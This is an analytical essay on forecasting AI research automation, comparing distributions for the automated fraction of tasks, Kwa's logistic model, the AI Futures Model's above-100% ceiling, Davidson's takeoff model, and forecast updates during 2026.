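A finite average can still depend on very few draws. In the logit-normal distribution with σ = 2, about half of the average comes from the 2.3% of draws in which f is above 99.8%. Few experts could say whether the probability of such draws should be 2.3% or 0.5%.

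Two distributions for f can share two percentiles and still give very different average speed-ups. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that f will be below 50% in some future year and a 5% chance that it will be above 99%. The logit-normal distribution with those percentiles has a median of 91% and an average speed-up of 27. The beta distribution with the same percentiles is roughly Beta(4.2, 0.94), which has a median of about 86%. Its average speed-up is infinite because its β is just below 1.

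### When an infinite average matters

If a piece of research would take people ten years without AI, and f stays constant, with AI it takes 10 × (1 − f) years. With f uniform between 0 and 1, the average is five years, even though the average speed-up is infinite. That infinite average comes from draws in which the work takes days or hours. The differences between these draws barely affect a forecast date, but they matter a great deal if the model instead estimates how much research gets done in a year.

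Automated work takes some time. If AI systems do their tasks k times as fast as people, and the tasks follow one another, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/k), which cannot exceed k. If f is uniform between 0 and 1, the average speed-up is 4.65 for k = 100 and 9.2 for k = 10,000. The modeller then has to estimate k, but k describes a property of the AI systems, unlike an arbitrary cut-off for f.

Kwa's model also limits how much automation increases research output. In it, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies the human labour available for each remaining task by 1/(1 − f), and research output rises with that labour raised to a power c. His assumptions put c between about 0.10 and 0.35. If computing power stays the same, automating 99% of tasks therefore multiplies labour per remaining task by 100 but research output by only 1.6 to 5. The average output multiplier over a uniform f is 1/(1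 − c), which is between 1.1 and 1.5.

So average labour is infinite, but whether the average rate of progress is also infinite depends on what else limits research. When c is below 1, a beta distribution gives a finite average rate of progress as long as β is above c.

### Kwa's curve

Kwa does not put a distribution directly on f in future years. In his February 2026 note for METR, f depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If E is effective compute and E₅₀ is the level at which AI systems can do half of the tasks, then

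ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × ln(E/E₅₀)

The log-odds of f, the fraction of AI research that is automated, increase linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so f follows a logistic curve. The parameter v measures how quickly automation increases as capability grows. Kwa estimates that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, where a higher value means slower automation.

He uses the logistic curve because it is simple and because it matches his intuition that, once AI systems do more than half of the research, each further unit of progress will automate a constant fraction of what remains. On his curve, reducing the human share from 10% to 1% takes about as much progress, measured in log effective compute, as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%.

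The slowness parameter has a large effect because it is an exponent. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the odds from 1 to 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v).

| Slowness, 1/v | Growth needed for 50% to 73% | Growth needed for 50% to 99% | Years for 50% to 99% at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | About 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | About 490,000-fold | 5.1 |
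| 4.2 | 67-fold | About 240 million-fold | 7.5 |

The last column uses the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, with software efficiency rising fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. These rates change in his simulation. Automation speeds up software research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of findings.

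Uncertainty about f in January 2026 affects the date of 99% automation much less than uncertainty about slowness does. At 13-fold growth a year and a slowness of 2.85, starting from 50% instead of 25% brings that date forward by about 1.2 years. Starting from 37.5%, raising the slowness from 1.5 to 4.2 delays it by 5.4 years. Kwa's sensitivity analysis also found large delays from higher slowness and from a higher β, which in his model is the rate at which software improvements get harder to find. The other parameters had modest effects.

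### What the triangular inputs rule out

Kwa drew each of these estimates independently from a triangular distribution, so his model gives no probability to a slowness below 1.5 or above 4.2. His colleague David Rein preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would raise the smallest possible growth needed from about 1,000-fold to about 15,000-fold.

Values just inside the limits are also rare, since a triangular density falls to zero at both ends. Kwa found that slow automation delays the result beyond 2036 only if slowness exceeds 3.6, and that a β of 0.9 alone gives 2034. He concluded that a date after 2036 would need high values of both. If both triangles peak in the middle, with β ranging from 0.3 to 1 as in his model, slowness has a 10% chance of exceeding 3.6 and β has a 4% chance of exceeding 0.9. The chance of both is 0.4% if the draws are independent, compared with 3.2% for uniform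 distributions over the same ranges.

A reader who discussed the note with Kwa thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model, but he argued against artificially widening the inputs to match it, because such a mismatch more likely comes from factors missing from the model. This is a reasonable objection to widening the inputs as a general allowance for error, but it is less persuasive when applied to the inputs' limits, which he described as educated guesses.

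The triangular distributions also change shape when the model transforms them. Kwa gives slowness a triangular distribution, but the equation uses its reciprocal, v. If slowness peaks at 2.85, v runs from 0.24 to 0.67 and peaks at 0.35, about a quarter of the way up its range. The sides of v's distribution are curved because equal steps in slowness are not equal steps in v.

Converting to effective compute distorts the triangular distribution much more. The growth needed to go from 50% to 99% automation has a median of about 490,000-fold and a mean of about 6 million-fold.

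Independent inputs can also produce correlated parameters. Kwa drew the total exponent on labour and computing power, and labour's share of that total, from separate triangular distributions. Multiplying them gives the labour exponent, c, and subtracting c from the total gives the exponent on computing power. Since a larger share for labour leaves less for computing power, the two exponents have a correlation of about −0.65 if the original triangles are symmetrical. This correlation is sensible, but someone who copied the two resulting ranges into another model and sampled them separately would lose it.

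### A ceiling above 100%

Kwa's curve approaches full automation without reaching it, which he considered a conservative assumption. His graphs stop at 99.9999%, a million-fold speed-up, to avoid numerical problems. His note simplified a 33-parameter model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. That model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats coding separately from *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

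In the AI Futures Model, the automated share of coding follows a logistic curve with a default ceiling of 105%. The share itself stops at 100%, but the higher ceiling lets the curve cross 100% at a finite level of effective compute. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the model's developers find unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, which introduces a model of AI and the economy, likewise assumes that any task eventually becomes automatable.

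The table compares the two ceilings when the underlying logistic curve is the same.

| Log-odds on the underlying curve | f, ceiling 100% | Speed-up | f, ceiling 105% | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 3.7 | 76.8% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8.4 | 92.5% | 13 |
| 2.9 | 94.8% | 19 | 99.5% | 210 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 21 | 100% | No limit |

Curves with different ceilings are hard to tell apart at first, but they reach 100% at very different levels of effective compute. A curve with a ceiling of K reaches 100% when the underlying odds are 1/(K − 1), which is 10 for a ceiling of 110%, 20 for 105% and 100 for 101%. At a slowness of 2.85, lowering the ceiling from 110% to 101% multiplies the effective compute needed for full automation by about 700, or 2.6 years of growth at 13-fold a year. Kwa called the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary", and measurements made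 while f is below 50% can do little to improve the estimate.

The automated fraction could also have a ceiling below 100% if laws or company rules reserve some tasks for people. With a ceiling of 95%, labour could never speed up more than 20-fold, however capable the machines became. A distribution for how slowly automation proceeds does not account for such a ceiling.

A ceiling above 100% also means that in any year some simulations will already have reached full automation, so f equals exactly 1 with positive probability. A beta or logit-normal distribution can represent this only with an added lump of probability at 1. The simple speed-up formula then has an infinite average, so the modeller has to include the time that machines take.

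In the AI Futures Model, AI at first does automated coding tasks only somewhat faster than humans, then speeds up. Once coding is fully automated in the model, the supply of computing power for experiments increasingly limits progress.

The AI Futures Model also allows slight substitution between tasks, so doing more of one can partly make up for doing less of another, whereas Kwa assumed no substitution. With slight substitution as set in the AI Futures Model, and unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the labour speed-up would be 1/(1 − f)^1.5 instead of 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, the speed-up would be 1,000 instead of 100. If f had a beta distribution, β would have to be above 1.5 for the average speed-up to be finite. A small change in how tasks combine can therefore matter as much as the choice of distribution family.

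### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

The first version of the AI Futures Model used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Kwa objected that one uncertain parameter in that method, which governs whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

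If uplift equals 1/(1 − f), then uplift minus one is the odds of f. Exponential growth in the odds is linear growth in the log-odds, so under that assumption the method is Kwa's logistic curve plotted against time. Giving uplift minus one a lognormal distribution also gives f a logit-normal one.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Over that period f, the fraction of coding that is automated, rises from 50% to 95%. Requiring an uplift of 32, the value in the full model's median case, adds less than four months. Because the target is a finite uplift, the date does not depend on how f changes between 97% and 100%.

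The present value was much less certain than Kwa's range of 25 to 50% suggests. The evidence that Kokotajlo considered included these estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| METR study, low end | 1.04 | 4% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | 1.7 | 41% |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 75% |

METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might stop them using it. Staff surveys probably give figures that are too high. These sources also measured somewhat different work, but the values of f they imply still extend well beyond both of Kwa's limits.

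The growth rate raises a similar problem. A doubling time of 5 months adds 1.66 to the log-odds each year, which corresponds to a slowness of 1.54 if effective compute grows 13-fold annually. If Kwa's triangle peaks in the middle, the probability of a value that low is only about 1 in 2,000. Anthropic's surveys, after an adjustment for one unusually capable model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This corresponds to a slowness of about 1.1, which is outside the triangle.

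The comparison is loose, because coding may be easier to automate than the rest of AI research and effective compute may have grown faster than Kwa assumed. But even if the surveys were exactly right, updating on them could not have given any probability to values outside the limits of his triangular distribution.

In the full AI Futures Model, the ceiling above 100% makes uplift minus one grow faster than exponentially as f approaches 1. The associated forecast is a weighted mixture of the uplift method, the older method based on task length, and a third based on AI companies' revenue. It can therefore have heavier tails than a single curve fitted to any one kind of evidence.

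### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes an earlier model of automation across the whole economy. The model uses an estimate of how much more effective compute is needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold, and he interpolated the levels of automation in between.

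The 20% starting point was a compromise. Davidson explained in his report for Open Philanthropy that a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

The uncertain input here is the gap, from which the model calculates f. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the gap's distribution ran from one to nine orders of magnitude and was densest around four. On a logarithmic scale, the gap has no upper limit close enough to matter, and the conversion keeps f between 0 and 1. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model use a logistic curve to keep f within the same bounds. None of the three models requires a beta or logit-normal distribution to be chosen for f in a future year, although the choices made for the gap or the slowness determine the distribution of f.

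Kwa's curve requires more growth in effective compute than Davidson's. Going from 20% to 99% takes between about 8,000-fold and 80 billion-fold growth on Kwa's curve, and Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% is near the low end of that range. This is partly because a logistic curve approaches its ceiling slowly. The difference is more striking because Kwa models AI research and Davidson models the whole economy, and one would expect AI research to be easier to automate.

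*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and ran 10,000 simulations with his parameter values, and another set with more aggressive assumptions about how much computing full automation requires. Epoch AI's results page describes the first set as sampled "according to Tom Davidson's beliefs" but does not name the distribution families. In that set, the time from 20% to 100% automation of research and development had a median of 4.3 years and a mean of 6.5 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 1.6 years, and a tenth took more than 14.6 years.

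Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* states that production and research each depend on capital, labour and effective compute as well as on the level of automation. Full automation does not produce infinite output in this model either, because machines that can do every task still need computing power to do them.

### The forecasts since February 2026

Newer forecasts have followed Kwa's median of 2032. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Eli Lifland's parameters gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for errors and omissions in the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026.

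The current forecast, from 10 November 2026, gives much shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

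Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

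Labour has diminishing returns in Kwa's formula, so making research 1.7 times as fast requires a labour speed-up of 1.7^(1/c). With c at its upper limit of 0.35, the labour speed-up is about 4.6, so f must be roughly 78%. With c at 0.2, the speed-up is about 14, and f must be roughly 93%.

His January inputs almost ruled this out. With each input in the middle of its range and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, AI would have made research 1.2 times as fast by November. With each input at its most favourable limit, research would have been 1.8 times as fast. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, fewer than one simulation in a million would reach 1.7.

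METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the AI-driven part would be about 1.2, in line with the middle of Kwa's ranges. AI might also have improved the choice of experiments, an effect his model leaves out. But if 1.7 is right, his input ranges were too narrow, his equations omitted something important, or both.

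Lifland and colleagues updated their model by keeping its parameter distributions and discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This method works only if some simulations match. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required the simulations to match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date was later, because this ruled out many of the futures in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.
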